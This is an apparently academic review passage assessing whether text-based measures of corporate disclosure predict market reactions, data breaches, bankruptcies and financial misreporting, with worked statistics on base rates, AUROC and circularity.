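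The results also depend on the period studied. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) asked why academics kept finding risk factors informative while the SEC kept complaining about them. Most of the academic evidence came from before the financial crisis, so they compared market reactions before and after it. According to Lyle and colleagues' summary, risk factors became less relevant to investors after 2008.

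If reactions to risk factors were fading, the 8 basis points that Hope and colleagues found could be an average of a larger effect in 2006 and a smaller one in 2011. Their sample runs across the crisis, and their regression lets the average price move differ from year to year but assumes that specificity has the same effect in every year. A researcher who wanted to use the score today would care about the later figure, and might want the effect estimated on filings made after the SEC's 2020 rule.

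### Investors who react late

An event study of filings assumes that investors read them promptly. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, give strong reasons to doubt this. They compared US firms' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same firms' reports for the same period a year earlier. Their four measures of similarity included how closely the two documents' word frequencies match, the share of words they have in common, and the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

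They then built a portfolio that bought shares in the firms whose reports had changed least and bet against those whose reports had changed most. After adjusting for standard risk factors, the most profitable version earned 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, while broader versions earned well under 1% a month. Firms that changed their reports also went on to have lower earnings and profitability, and changes to the section on risk factors were especially informative. Yet the researchers found no price reaction when the reports came out, and prices took months to reflect the bad news in the text.

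If this is right, a test based on the filing date can reject a measure that works. Suppose a change in a firm's risk factors warrants a 6% fall in its share price, and the fall is spread evenly over the next year. With about 250 trading days in a year, a three-day window would capture roughly 0.07 percentage points of the fall, and the researcher would conclude that investors had learned almost nothing. The test can also make the opposite error, because a filing can produce a jump on the day if it is easy to read quickly, while a more important change on page 40 produces none.

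A longer window helps with the delay but makes the result depend much more on the model of expected returns. An error of a tenth of a percentage point a month in the model is trivial over three days, but over a year it adds up to more than a full point, many times the effect that Hope and colleagues found. High returns on the portfolio could therefore mean that investors were slow to react, or that firms with stable reports carry a risk that the model leaves out. The later fall in profits favours the first explanation, since a missing risk factor wouldn't by itself make profits fall.

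Later work on individual risk factors is consistent with this result. According to Lyle and colleagues, Gaulin (2017) found that newly added risk factors help to predict declines in earnings and losses. That test uses an outcome from the accounts instead of the share price, so it doesn't depend on how quickly investors read or on a model of expected returns. It does not replicate the trading result, however, and a strategy that worked on filings up to 2014 may have stopped working since, because anyone can now run the comparison and traders who do so will push prices towards the right level sooner.

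If so, the reaction on the filing date should grow as more investors use software to compare reports, even if firms write as they did before. A measure of change could then fail a three-day test on filings from 2005 and pass it on filings from 2025 because investors had become better at spotting changes.

Critics of boilerplate would give a low mark to a firm that files nearly the same report every year, but in *Lazy Prices* the shares of such firms did better. Their higher returns do not show that repetition is good disclosure. A firm with nothing new to report can repeat itself honestly, while a firm that has lost a major customer has to rewrite something. The returns reflect what happened to the two businesses, and an investor could learn about both from accurate reports.

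### News, truth and conduct

Price movements are good evidence of whether investors found something new in a document, provided they read it in time. Disclosure quality is broader than novelty. If a firm announces in January that it will lose its largest customer and describes the loss precisely in its 10-K in March, the price may not move in March. An event study would then count the passage as uninformative, even though it is specific, accurate and useful to anyone reading about the firm for the first time. Firms that keep investors well informed all year should tend to have the smallest price reactions to their filings.

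A reaction also does not show that the text was true, because investors who believe a false statement trade on it just as they would on a true one. Prices correct if the truth comes out, but they may do so years after the three-day window has closed. Judges who read the same specific wording with hindsight may well reach the opposite verdict from investors who read it on the day.

A firm's later conduct is even harder to infer from its share price. If a chemicals firm promises to spend $20 million on safety valves over two years and its shares rise 1%, the rise reflects what investors expect the valves to be worth, multiplied by how likely they think the firm is to install them. If the firm quietly spends the money on something else and no valve fails, investors may never learn of it, in which case the 1% gain will remain.

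## Risks that later came true: data breaches and bankruptcies

Share prices and analysts' forecasts reflect what people expect to go wrong at a firm. Researchers can instead compare disclosures with what later does go wrong. Cyber risk suits this approach because most listed firms now describe the danger of an attack, and hackers break into a few of them soon afterwards. The share of US firms discussing the subject in their risk factors rose from 29% in 2007 to about 90% by 2018, according to *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca and colleagues, 2020).

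*The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (Wang, Kannan and Ulmer, 2013), an early study, compared what firms wrote about information security in filings such as the 10-K with the breaches that the media later reported. It used a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of questions. The first question might be whether a firm mentions customer data and, if it does, the next might be whether it describes any safeguards. Each branch ends in a prediction of either a breach or no breach. A program picks the questions that best separate firms with reported breaches from those without.

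The decision tree classified firms correctly about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that breach announcements were less likely to follow passages about mitigating the risk. A firm with weak security could easily copy such a passage, but apparently too few did to hide the difference.

The finding may not carry over to today's reports. A study published in 2013 must rely mostly on reports filed before October 2011, when the SEC issued guidance on cyber disclosure. Only 39% of firms discussed cyber risk in 2010, so discussing it at all could be informative. Nearly every firm now does, so readers can distinguish firms only by the wording they use.

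### What an accuracy of 77% is worth

An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which here is the share of firms that suffer a breach. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 firms suffer one within a year, and that a model flags 70% of those firms and 20% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| No breach | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,100 | 7,900 | 10,000 |

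Only 140 of the 2,100 flagged firms, or about 7%, suffer a breach. False alarms far outnumber correct flags because there are 49 times as many firms without a breach as with one. The model classifies about 80% of all firms correctly, but a model that flagged no firms would classify about 98% correctly.

The flags are still informative, because a flagged firm is almost nine times as likely to suffer a breach as an unflagged one, which has a 0.8% chance. An insurer could use that difference to set premiums. But 14 out of 15 flagged firms do not suffer a breach, so an investor who sold the shares of every flagged firm would usually be wrong.

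Researchers who study rare events often collect the affected firms and a similar number of unaffected ones. In an evenly split sample, the same model would have an accuracy of 75%, and 78% of the firms it flagged would have suffered a breach. Applying that 78% to the whole market would overstate a flagged firm's risk more than tenfold. AUROC is 0.75 in both samples, so it is a better basis for comparing studies, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a user will face.

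The real base rate of breaches may be well below 2%. Florackis and colleagues found 175 attacks in a sample of about 35,000 firm-years (one firm in one year), or roughly 0.5% a year. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the flagged firms would suffer a breach.

### Resemblance to hacked firms

Florackis and colleagues score how closely a firm's cyber text resembles that of recently hacked firms. Their program first extracts the sentences about cyber risk from Item 1A. It counts a sentence containing "attack", for instance, only if "cyber" also appears and "terrorist" does not. It then counts how often each of 3,210 word roots occurs, which turns the text into a list of numbers. The researchers compare this list with the list for each firm that suffered a major attack in the year before the filing, using cosine similarity:

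similarity(x, y) = Σ xₖyₖ / (√Σxₖ² × √Σyₖ²)

Here xₖ and yₖ are the number of times the first and second firms, respectively, use word k. The result is 1 if the firms use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. A firm's score is its average similarity to the hacked firms.

Suppose a hacked firm uses "breach" four times, "customer" three times and no other words. A firm that uses them eight and six times has a similarity of 1, because only the proportions matter. A firm that uses "breach" three times and "insurance" four times has a similarity of 12/25, or 0.48.

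In the real data, the highest score was 0.684, for the 2018 report of the pharmacy chain Walgreens Boots Alliance. The company acknowledged that it and businesses it dealt with had experienced threats to their data and systems. The timber company Weyerhaeuser scored 0.036 in 2015, when it wrote that it and its service providers used security measures they believed were adequate. Firms whose reports don't discuss cybersecurity score zero.

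The main test is a regression of attacks on the previous year's score, with controls including the firm's size, age, profitability, governance, industry and history of attacks. A score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.93, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 2.5. Florackis and colleagues describe this as a 92.70% rise in probability. Strictly, it is a rise in the odds, but the two are almost the same for such a rare event. More importantly, the rise is relative. At a base rate of 0.5%, the firm's chance of an attack goes up to just under 1%.

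Simpler facts about a firm matter more. An increase of one standard deviation in size multiplies the odds by about 4.5, as does a previous attack. The text adds to these facts but can't replace them. The model was fitted to all the years together, so its coefficients don't show how well the score would rank firms in a year the model had not seen.

The researchers compared their score with two alternatives. The number of sentences about cyber risk predicted attacks to some extent, but much less well than the score. A probability of attack estimated from firms' characteristics in earlier years had no significant relation with later attacks. This is odd, because firm size strongly predicts attacks in the main regression. The estimates may be poor because they were based on only about 13 attacks a year.

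### Has the answer leaked into the measure?

Florackis and colleagues built their measure from past attacks and then tested it on attacks, so the test may be circular. A firm that suffers a major attack in 2013 joins the group of hacked firms. If it files much the same text the next year, its own earlier text could raise its score. If hackers then attack it again, the score will seem to have predicted the second attack, when it only reflected the first.

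The effect could be large because the comparison group is small. The major attacks cover only 54 firm-years over 13 years, or about four firms a year. If a firm's similarity to three other hacked firms is 0.4 and its similarity to its own earlier text is 1, including that text raises its score from 0.40 to 0.55, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

The researchers compared each report only with firms attacked before its filing date and predicted attacks in the following year. They also included a variable for previous attacks, which should absorb much of the effect of repeated attacks on the same firm.

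A more convincing check uses the attacks that major news outlets didn't cover, because these never placed a firm in the comparison group. If circularity produced the result, the score should predict these attacks poorly. Instead, higher scores went with 2.3 times the odds of such an attack, compared with 1.6 times for major attacks. The gap could be due to chance, but circularity would produce a gap in the opposite direction.

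Firms also borrow wording from each other, so a high score might only mean that a firm shares an industry or auditor with the hacked firms. The score still predicted attacks when the researchers dropped firms in the same industries as the hacked firms, and when they compared each firm only with hacked firms that had a different auditor. As a placebo test, they also compared each firm's Item 1A, without the cyber text, with the same section at the hacked firms. This similarity did not consistently predict attacks, so the predictive information seems to be in the cyber text.

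Finally, the researchers tested their score on an attack that happened after they first submitted their paper. In December 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had compromised its products, through which they reached many of its customers. Firms with higher scores in 2018 or 2017 were more likely to be among 38 listed customers of SolarWinds. The test isn't circular, because the scores predate the attack, but being a customer does not mean that a firm was breached. The result mainly shows that the score identifies firms with computer systems that hackers could reach this way.

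### Measures that do not use hacked firms

Another way to avoid circularity is to leave hacked firms out of the measure. In *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia*, presented at the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Maréchal and Monnet compared 10-Ks with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods. They used a neural network to represent each paragraph of a 10-K as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then matched each paragraph to the closest of 785 descriptions of attack techniques. A firm's score is roughly the average closeness of these matches.

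The score weakly predicts cyber news in the firm's 8-Ks, the reports that US listed firms file between annual reports when something important happens. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds of such news by about 1.4, and the pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 when a model predicts no better than the average rate, never exceeds 0.021.

The outcome is also only an indirect measure of incidents, because it records whether the word "cyber" appeared in an 8-K within 12 months. A firm might use the word to report a breach, to announce a new head of security, or in the standard warnings attached to its quarterly results. In the last case, the score would only be using one piece of boilerplate to predict another. Maréchal and Monnet sensibly interpret the score as a sign of exposure to cyber risk, or of awareness or discussion of it, rather than as a record of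 incidents. They also point out that a rule that took effect around the start of 2024 requires firms to report cyber incidents in 8-Ks. Later filings should allow a better test, at least for incidents that firms consider material.

Wu (2025), in *Essays on Cybersecurity Risks*, used a simpler measure, the frequency of cyber terms in 70,105 annual filings by 8,727 firms. Firms that used these terms more often were more likely to suffer a breach later. Inflation terms had no such relation, so the result doesn't come from a general habit of writing about risk.

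But Wu found the opposite relation when measuring the tone of the cyber text instead of its amount. In 6,594 reports from 803 firms, a more negative tone, as rated by GPT-4 or FinBERT, was associated with fewer later breaches. Wu suggests that firms that write cautiously also manage the risk more actively. This is plausible, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, since firms with more to fear have reason to sound gloomy. Wu's result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with that of Wang and colleagues, who found that fewer breaches followed passages about mitigation, which would be expected to sound positive.

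### Firms that rewrite their warnings after a breach

Breaches also affect what firms write. *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?* (Chen, Henry and Jiang, 2022) compared 279 firm-years with a data breach to 279 similar firm-years without one. Both groups added text about cybersecurity to their risk factors from one annual report to the next, but the breached firms added significantly more.

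The difference appeared only after severe breaches. Chen and colleagues judged severity by the kind and amount of data lost, where the breach came from, and whether the hackers used the data. Drawing on a model by Kamiya and colleagues, they argue that an attack should change a firm's warnings only if managers learn from it that the risk is bigger than they had thought. Managers may learn nothing new from a minor breach, but they could also stay silent because they would rather not bring up the subject.

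An earlier study by Hilary and colleagues found no significant increase in cyber disclosure after breaches. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and their own to the earlier study's shorter list of keywords. If they are right, the choice of search words can determine whether researchers conclude that risk factors are informative.

These results come closer to evidence of quality than a correlation with later breaches does, because they show managers changing a firm's text when the facts change. But Chen and colleagues measured the amount of text, and a firm can add a page of generic warnings as easily as a page about what went wrong. The increase was also larger when the media paid more attention to the firm's cyber problems, so firms may mostly be telling investors what the press has already reported.

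Investors seem to notice when a firm says less. Shares in breached firms fell around the filing date when the firms cut their cybersecurity disclosures, whether or not the breach was severe, but did not move significantly when the firms added to them. Chen and colleagues infer that investors expect more disclosure after a breach.

Because breaches change the text, the prediction studies are also harder to interpret. If a breach leads a firm to write more, and firms with one breach tend to have another, the amount of text will predict the second breach even if managers foresaw nothing. Wu found both patterns. A researcher who omits past breaches from the model will therefore overestimate how much information the text adds about future breaches.

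### Which breaches get into the data

All of these tests can count a breach only if the firm discovers it, the news becomes public, and the people compiling the database include it. Florackis and colleagues took their data on attacks from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects reports of data breaches. They kept only cases in which outsiders obtained personal information by hacking or malware. This excludes employees who leak customer records, and hackers who steal a chemical formula or shut down a factory without taking personal information.

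Firms have some choice over what they announce. Chen and colleagues cite work by Amir and colleagues on managers who withhold news of breaches. General Motors wrote in its 2017 report that it had experienced security breaches and similar events but that they were immaterial, which gives readers no way to count them. After the SolarWinds attack, Florackis and colleagues searched firms' 8-Ks and found none in which an affected customer disclosed the breach, even though the attack had reached several large federal agencies.

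The gaps would matter less if they were random. Suppose hackers break into 4% of careful firms and 6% of careless firms each year, and that careful firms discover and announce three-quarters of their breaches while careless firms discover and announce a quarter. The database will then show breaches at 3% of careful firms and 1.5% of careless ones. A text measure that picks out careful firms will appear to predict breaches, even though hackers break into those firms less often.

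There are signs that undetected or unreported breaches could affect the results. In the study by Florackis and colleagues, firms with higher scores had more independent directors and were more likely to have a risk committee. Large firms also attract more hackers and more journalists, so part of the strong relation between size and attacks may reflect publicity. Research on fraud has the same difficulty because some misconduct is never detected.

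Data breaches are an especially awkward test of disclosure quality because the record of them depends partly on what firms disclose. A firm that is frank in its annual report is probably also frank about its breaches, so better disclosers will have more breaches on record.

### Bankruptcy and the accounts

Bankruptcy is harder to hide than a data breach, because a firm has to file for it in court on a known date. Investors also have accounting figures that bear directly on bankruptcy risk, so researchers can test whether the text of a firm's disclosures adds any information to those figures.

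Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives*, built a stress score from phrases in the business description, the risk factors and management's discussion of results. They sorted the phrases into five groups: shortage of cash, trouble with debt, declining operations, restructuring and legal distress, and fragility of the business. Within each group, a severe phrase such as "going concern" earns 4 points, a moderate one 2 and a mild one 1, and a reassuring one such as "sufficient liquidity" takes away 1.5. The total for a group cannot fall below zero. The score for each group is then

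group score = 100 × (1 − e^(−0.28 × points))

and the stress score is the average of the five. One severe phrase gives a group score of 67, and a second raises it only to 89. This limits the effect of repetition, as does a rule that each phrase can count in at most three paragraphs of a report.

The sample has 40,475 firm-years from 2010 to 2021, of which 128 ended in bankruptcy within a year of the filing. The researchers fitted their models on about 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, which contained 34 bankruptcies. The accounting ratios cover size, debt, liquidity, profit and cash flow:

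| Model | AUROC | Bankruptcies in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting ratios alone | 0.832 | 15 of 34 |
| Ratios and general negative or uncertain words | 0.860 | 17 of 34 |
| Ratios and stress score | 0.902 | 22 of 34 |

The stress score raised AUROC by 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.11. The gain was almost identical when Zhang and colleagues left out bankruptcies in the first 30 days after the filing, so it doesn't come only from firms that were about to fail. The gain fell to just under 0.05 when they fitted the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, which is closer to how a lender would use them. Bankruptcy is also rare enough that, even with the stress score, roughly 97% of the 765 or so firm-years in the riskiest tenth did not end in bankruptcy within the year.

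This is a proper test of incremental validity, but the accounting model looks too easy to beat. The ratio of debt to assets is 0.250 at the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. At least half of the observations therefore have practically the same value, which suggests that the researchers filled in missing figures with a default. The average firm's annual loss is almost nine times its total assets, which must reflect some very unusual firms or data errors. A simplified version of Ohlson's bankruptcy model had an AUROC of 0.454, so it ranked firms slightly worse than chance. The text would probably add less to a model with better accounting data.

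The comparison also leaves out share prices, although investors can see a falling price without reading anything. The text is not entirely independent of the accounts either. When a report expresses "substantial doubt" that the firm can continue as a going concern, managers or auditors have usually already examined its cash and debts, so the score partly reflects their conclusion.

The bankruptcy records come from the Florida-UCLA-LoPucki database, which covers large public companies, so a small listed firm that went bankrupt may be counted as a survivor. This could distort the role of firm size in the accounting model. The sample also includes only industries with a reasonable number of recorded bankruptcies, so the results may not apply to other industries.

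### Exposure, quality and the number of events

Most of these results validate measures of exposure to risk. Hacked firms write similar things about cyber risk, and firms close to bankruptcy write about defaults and cash shortages, but neither pattern shows that these firms write better annual reports than their competitors.

The hacked-firm score is a particularly poor guide to disclosure quality. A firm scores high by writing like other firms, which is close to what critics mean by boilerplate. If it replaced its standard warnings with an exact account of its own weak points, its score could easily fall. Yet the score predicts attacks, which suggests that even fairly standardized text can carry information about risk.

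Two findings have some bearing on disclosure quality. Firms write more about cyber risk after severe breaches, which suggests that they update their warnings when they learn something. Breaches are also less frequent after firms write about mitigation, which would be evidence of quality if it meant that firms describe their safeguards truthfully. It could also mean that safer firms have more safeguards to write about, or that firms that describe their safeguards announce fewer of their breaches.

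A direct test would compare how well warnings separate risky from safe firms when the text is specific and when it is vague. None of these studies reports such a test, and there may be too few recorded attacks for one. Suppose a researcher divides the 175 attacks found by Florackis and colleagues between firms with specific text and firms with vague text, and then splits each group of firms into equal halves by how strongly they warn. Suppose also that among the specific firms, 61 attacks hit the half with stronger warnings and 26 hit the other half, while among the vague firms the numbers are 53 and 35. The warnings are more informative in the specific group, with a ratio of 2.3 compared with 1.5, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the researcher would need about four times as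 many attacks.

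## Restatements, fraud and enforcement actions

Misreporting seems to be a closer test of disclosure quality than a data breach or bankruptcy, which can happen soon after a firm publishes an honest and detailed annual report. If a firm later has to correct its report, the original gave readers wrong figures. But researchers can observe only the misreporting that a firm, a regulator or a shareholder's lawyer has made public, and each of these has different reasons for looking for it.

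### How researchers label misreporting

Restatements are a common label. When a US listed firm decides that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has published, it reports this in an 8-K. Most restatements correct honest mistakes, so *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research* (Hennes, Leone and Miller, 2008) separates errors from irregularities, which look deliberate. It classes a restatement as an irregularity if the firm describes it with a word such as "fraud", or if the SEC, the Department of Justice or independent investigators looked into it. Share prices fell by 14% when firms announced irregularities and by 2% when they announced errors. Most of the irregularities led to a class action alleging fraud, compared with one of the errors.

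A text measure that predicts restatements in general mostly predicts mistakes. Managers may not know about a mistake when they write the report, and if they don't, they can't disclose it, however candid they are.

A stricter label is the Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release, which the SEC publishes when it takes action over a firm's accounts. These cases tend to have stronger evidence of intent to mislead, but the SEC lacks the resources to pursue every suspect. The CFA Institute (2017), summarising a study that used these releases, puts the rate of detected fraud at about 1% a year.

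Shareholder suits depend on lawyers, who have little to gain unless investors have lost money. Dechow and colleagues (2011) note in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* that firms facing such suits tend to be those whose share prices have fallen sharply. Whether a suit survives depends partly on how judges interpret the firm's wording.

*Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* describes research by Yust and three colleagues on SEC cases and shareholder suits from 1998 to 2014. The SEC often doesn't allege fraud in its cases, and courts often dismiss the suits. A researcher who used only SEC cases would also miss the "Repo 105" accounting of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008. Many restatements that a widely used database marks as fraudulent also come with no credible allegation of fraud.

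*Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff et al., 2017) finds that results often depend on which database researchers use. It compares four popular databases with detailed histories of 1,243 cases in which US authorities penalised a firm for financial misrepresentation. A typical case involved about ten public events, such as a press release, a restatement and a lawsuit, but each database records only one kind of event. When the researchers repeated a test from one database using another, they got the same result only 39% of the time. The share of recorded events that had led to fraud charges ranged from 2.6% to 42.6% across the databases.

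The databases also dated the misconduct late, on average between 109 and 1,008 days after the first public news of it. This can mislead tests of a text measure, because a firm may file an annual report after the news breaks but before the date in the database. If that report discusses the investigation, the measure will seem to have predicted misconduct that was already public.

### Language on earnings calls

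Some researchers look for signs of misreporting in earnings calls, the quarterly calls on which executives present their results and answer analysts' questions. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) reviews psychological theories that conflict on whether liars are vaguer than honest people. Inventing a story takes effort, which suggests that liars will give less detail. But liars who prepare carefully may give more specific answers than honest people. Even with a perfect record of who lied, a researcher therefore could not say before testing whether specific language should count for or against an executive.

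Larcker and Zakolyukina analysed 29,663 call transcripts from September 2003 to May 2007. They measured 19 features of the language used by chief executives and chief financial officers, mostly counts of particular kinds of words. They labelled a call deceptive if the firm later restated that quarter's results, using four definitions of increasing severity. The broadest required a sign of trouble such as a late filing or a change of auditor, and covered 14% of the chief financial officers' calls. The narrowest required an enforcement release and covered less than 2%.

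AUROC rose from 0.58 with the broadest definition to 0.67 with the narrowest for finance chiefs, and from 0.57 to 0.63 for chief executives. Executives on deceptive calls more often used phrases such as "you know" and "everybody knows", which appeal to common knowledge instead of giving facts. Deceptive chief executives also used more words like "fantastic" and fewer that expressed anxiety.

These results are better than chance but too weak to justify accusing an executive. An investigator who flagged the highest-scoring 10% of finance chiefs' calls would catch about 27% of the calls linked to enforcement releases, but more than 95% of the flagged calls would have no such link.

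The accuracy may also be somewhat too high because Larcker and Zakolyukina split the calls at random between the data used to fit their models and the data used to test them. A firm that restates a whole year can contribute four calls by the same finance chief, some in each set. Part of the accuracy could then come from matching that person's way of talking.

They also compared language with accounting models on the same calls. Dechow and colleagues' accounting model had an AUROC of only 0.53 with the broadest definition, compared with 0.57 for finance chiefs' language. The accounting model did better at predicting enforcement releases, scoring 0.73 against 0.66. Dechow and colleagues had built it for that purpose, which probably explains much of the reversal. A researcher who tested only one of these outcomes would have reached an incomplete conclusion about whether language or accounting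 figures work better.

### Words and topics in written reports

The Smith School of Business' *Sniffing Out Fraud Word by Word* explains that preset lists of deceptive words, like general-purpose lists of negative words, often work poorly on business documents. In *Accounting Variables, Deception, and a Bag of Words*, Purda and Skillicorn (2015) instead had a program learn which words distinguish fraudulent reports from truthful ones. They applied it to management's discussion of results and compared the probability of truth it produced with eight other detection tools.

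*What Are You Saying?* (Brown, Crowley and Elliott, 2020) reports that the learned list outperformed preset lists and financial measures. Purda and Skillicorn also found more deceptive and negative language in the truthful reports, the opposite of the assumption behind the preset lists.

Brown and colleagues' own study asks what firms write about instead of how they write. They applied a topic model to 131,528 10-Ks from 1994 to 2012 and measured the share of each report that dealt with each topic. They fitted their models on five years of reports and tested them on the following year. The financial variables in the comparison are an expanded version of those used by Dechow and colleagues. The AUROC for each label was as follows:

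| Label | Misreported filings | Financial variables | Topics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement releases | 505 | 0.708 | 0.680 | 0.742 |
| Restatements that look deliberate | 527 | 0.597 | 0.616 | 0.632 |
| Amended 10-Ks that suggest irregularities | 697 | 0.589 | 0.616 | 0.630 |

Adding topics to the financial variables raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, and none of the three gains is likely to be due to chance. This is good evidence of incremental validity. But the topics are closer to a measure of exposure than of disclosure quality. Misreporting firms wrote more about mergers and share transactions, which give managers a reason to inflate results, and even an honest firm has to write about buying another company.

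The label based on amended 10-Ks also has more errors than Brown and colleagues suggest. They used a program to search the amendments for signs of an irregularity, then checked 20 amendments the program hadn't flagged and found one irregularity. They don't regard missed cases as a major concern, but firms routinely file amendments. If 5% of, say, 10,000 unflagged amendments involved an irregularity, 500 misreported filings would count as clean.

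Their results for writing style bear more directly on disclosure quality, but they are inconsistent. Among the restatements, misreported filings were easier to read than other filings, by 0.2 years of schooling on the Fog index. Among the amended reports they were harder to read, by 0.5 years, and among the enforcement cases there was no significant difference. On the Coleman-Liau index, another readability formula, the misreported filings in the amended group were slightly easier to read. Support for the claim that unreadable reports hide misconduct therefore depends on how misreporting is identified and which formula is used.

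Length showed a similar pattern. Misreported filings in the amended group were about a third longer than the others, but there was no significant difference in length under the other two labels. Firms that write long reports probably write long amendments too, which would give the search program more text in which to find suspicious words.

Hoberg and Lewis (2017), as summarised by Brown and colleagues, compared firms facing enforcement releases with others in their industry. During the years of misreporting, the firms facing releases promoted their sales performance more but gave fewer quantitative details about their results. A critic of vague disclosure would expect this, but the misreporting firms in the study were those the SEC had caught, and a firm that hid its misreporting behind plenty of invented detail may have been harder to catch.

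### What text adds to public information

Firms that restate differ from other firms in size, age and industry, so their executives talk about different things. A text model can therefore predict restatements by recognising the kind of firm that tends to restate. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) describes a test designed to separate this effect from any warning in the language itself.

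The researchers started with 8,903 restatement notices from 2005 to 2024. Few of the firms had a public transcript of an earnings call from the year before the notice, and after further checks 109 calls remained. The researchers matched each call with two control calls by firms with no recorded notice. The controls came from the same quarter and, in most cases, the same industry.

The model gives each of the three calls in a set a risk score. The set counts as 1 if the call before the restatement scores higher than both controls, one half if it scores higher than only one, and 0 if it scores higher than neither. The average over the sets is an AUROC, where 0.5 means chance. Because the calls in a set come from the same quarter, the model can't raise its AUROC by learning that many firms restated in 2021.

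A simple model based on the words in the transcripts had an AUROC of 0.628 (95% confidence interval 0.555 to 0.702). On its own, this result would support the claim that executives' language gives a warning.

The researchers then built a baseline that ignores the transcripts. It uses facts such as the firm's size, growth and losses, and whether it had recently changed its auditor or told the SEC that a report would be late. This baseline scored 0.651, slightly higher than the text. Adding the text to it gave the following results:

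| Test | Matched sets | Public information | Text | Gain from adding text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 109 | 0.651 | 0.628 | 0.000 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Without blank-cheque cases | 80 | 0.625 | 0.562 | −0.025 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Fitted on cases up to 2019, tested on later ones | 69 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.014 (−0.03 to 0.06) |

A blank-cheque company, or SPAC, raises money from investors to buy a private business, which then becomes a listed firm. Many issued warrants, which give the holder a right to buy shares later at a set price. In April 2021 the SEC's staff published a statement on how existing accounting rules applied to the warrants, and many restatements followed. The text model was best at ranking restatements about warrants and similar items, with an AUROC of 0.82 on 17 sets, but without the blank-cheque cases it was no longer clearly better than chance.

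Much of the text's success can be explained without supposing that anyone was hiding something. Executives who talk about a young industry and a recent listing are easy to recognise, and their firms had to restate because of a common accounting problem.

The words also changed little as the restatement approached. In the sets with older transcripts, the model had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same firms' calls from two to three years earlier, compared with 0.58 on the last call before the notice. The model was apparently detecting lasting features of the firms. But this doesn't rule out deception, since the accounting problem may already have existed during the earlier calls.

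The test closest to a vagueness score used a language model to rate how directly executives answered 5,850 questions from analysts. Evasive answers predicted restatements with an AUROC of 0.57 (interval 0.49 to 0.65). The ratings were not very reliable, because a second model's ratings agreed with them only modestly (Cohen's kappa 0.37).

### What "inconclusive" means

Efe and colleagues call the gain from adding text inconclusive. Under the rule they had set for using that word, they would rule out a useful gain only if the top of the 95% interval was below 0.05. The intervals in the table treat the fitted models as fixed, although a different sample of firms would have produced different models. When the researchers refitted the models for each simulated sample, the interval for all cases widened to between −0.05 and 0.11.

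That interval includes zero, the gains of about 0.04 that Brown and colleagues found for topics, and the gain of 0.07 that Zhang and colleagues found when they added their stress score to accounting ratios for predicting bankruptcy. The study therefore doesn't contradict the earlier findings or prove that text adds nothing. If the true gain were zero, the interval would have to extend less than 0.05 on either side to rule out a gain of 0.05, which would require roughly 280 matched sets instead of 109.

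Text is still modestly associated with restatements. Among calls in the same set with the same baseline score, the odds of a restatement were 1.40 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in the text score (interval 1.05 to 1.87). This is consistent with the lack of any gain in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if the baseline gives one firm a 40% risk and its control 30%, and the text raises the first figure to 60%, the change is useful to a lender setting an interest rate but leaves the order the same.

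The association is not strong evidence. Its p-value ranged from 0.036 to 0.075 when the researchers controlled for the firms' characteristics directly instead of through the baseline score. They also did not plan the comparison with public information until they had seen the first text result, and they did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

### Language models that already know the outcome

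Efe and colleagues also gave a large language model the transcripts, with the names of companies and people masked, and asked whether each firm would announce a restatement within 12 months. The model scored 0.665, and adding its predictions to the baseline raised AUROC by 0.069, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.13. This was the only gain from text whose interval excluded zero.

They then asked the model which company each masked transcript came from. It gave the exact ticker, the code under which a firm's shares trade, for 66% of the transcripts. None of those transcripts contained the ticker, so the model must have identified the firms from what the executives discussed. Given only a firm's name and the date of the call, it predicted restatements with an AUROC of 0.651, almost as well as when given the whole transcript.

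The model came out in 2026, after the restatements had happened, so its training data may have included news about them. It could have scored well by recalling that news instead of analysing the transcripts. Still, recognising a firm doesn't prove that the model recalled its restatement. With the name-only score added to the baseline, the transcript still raised AUROC by 0.060, although the interval now just included zero. The model might have found a real signal in the text, or the details of a call might have helped it recall more than the name alone did.

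Heavier masking doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers removed every capitalised word, number and year, the model still identified the firm in 63% of transcripts, under a slightly looser definition of a match. Such masking also removes the names, amounts and dates that a specificity score counts, so text masked heavily enough to hide the firm would no longer be a fair test of whether detail is informative.

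The same concern applies when researchers use a language model to rate old reports for vagueness and then compare the ratings with what happened next. A model trained on text about a scandal may rate the firm's earlier wording as evasive because of it. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a model whose training data end before the events, or by fixing the ratings first and testing them against later events. At the least, they can report how well the model predicts from the firm's name alone, as Efe and colleagues did.

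### Misreporting that nobody discovers

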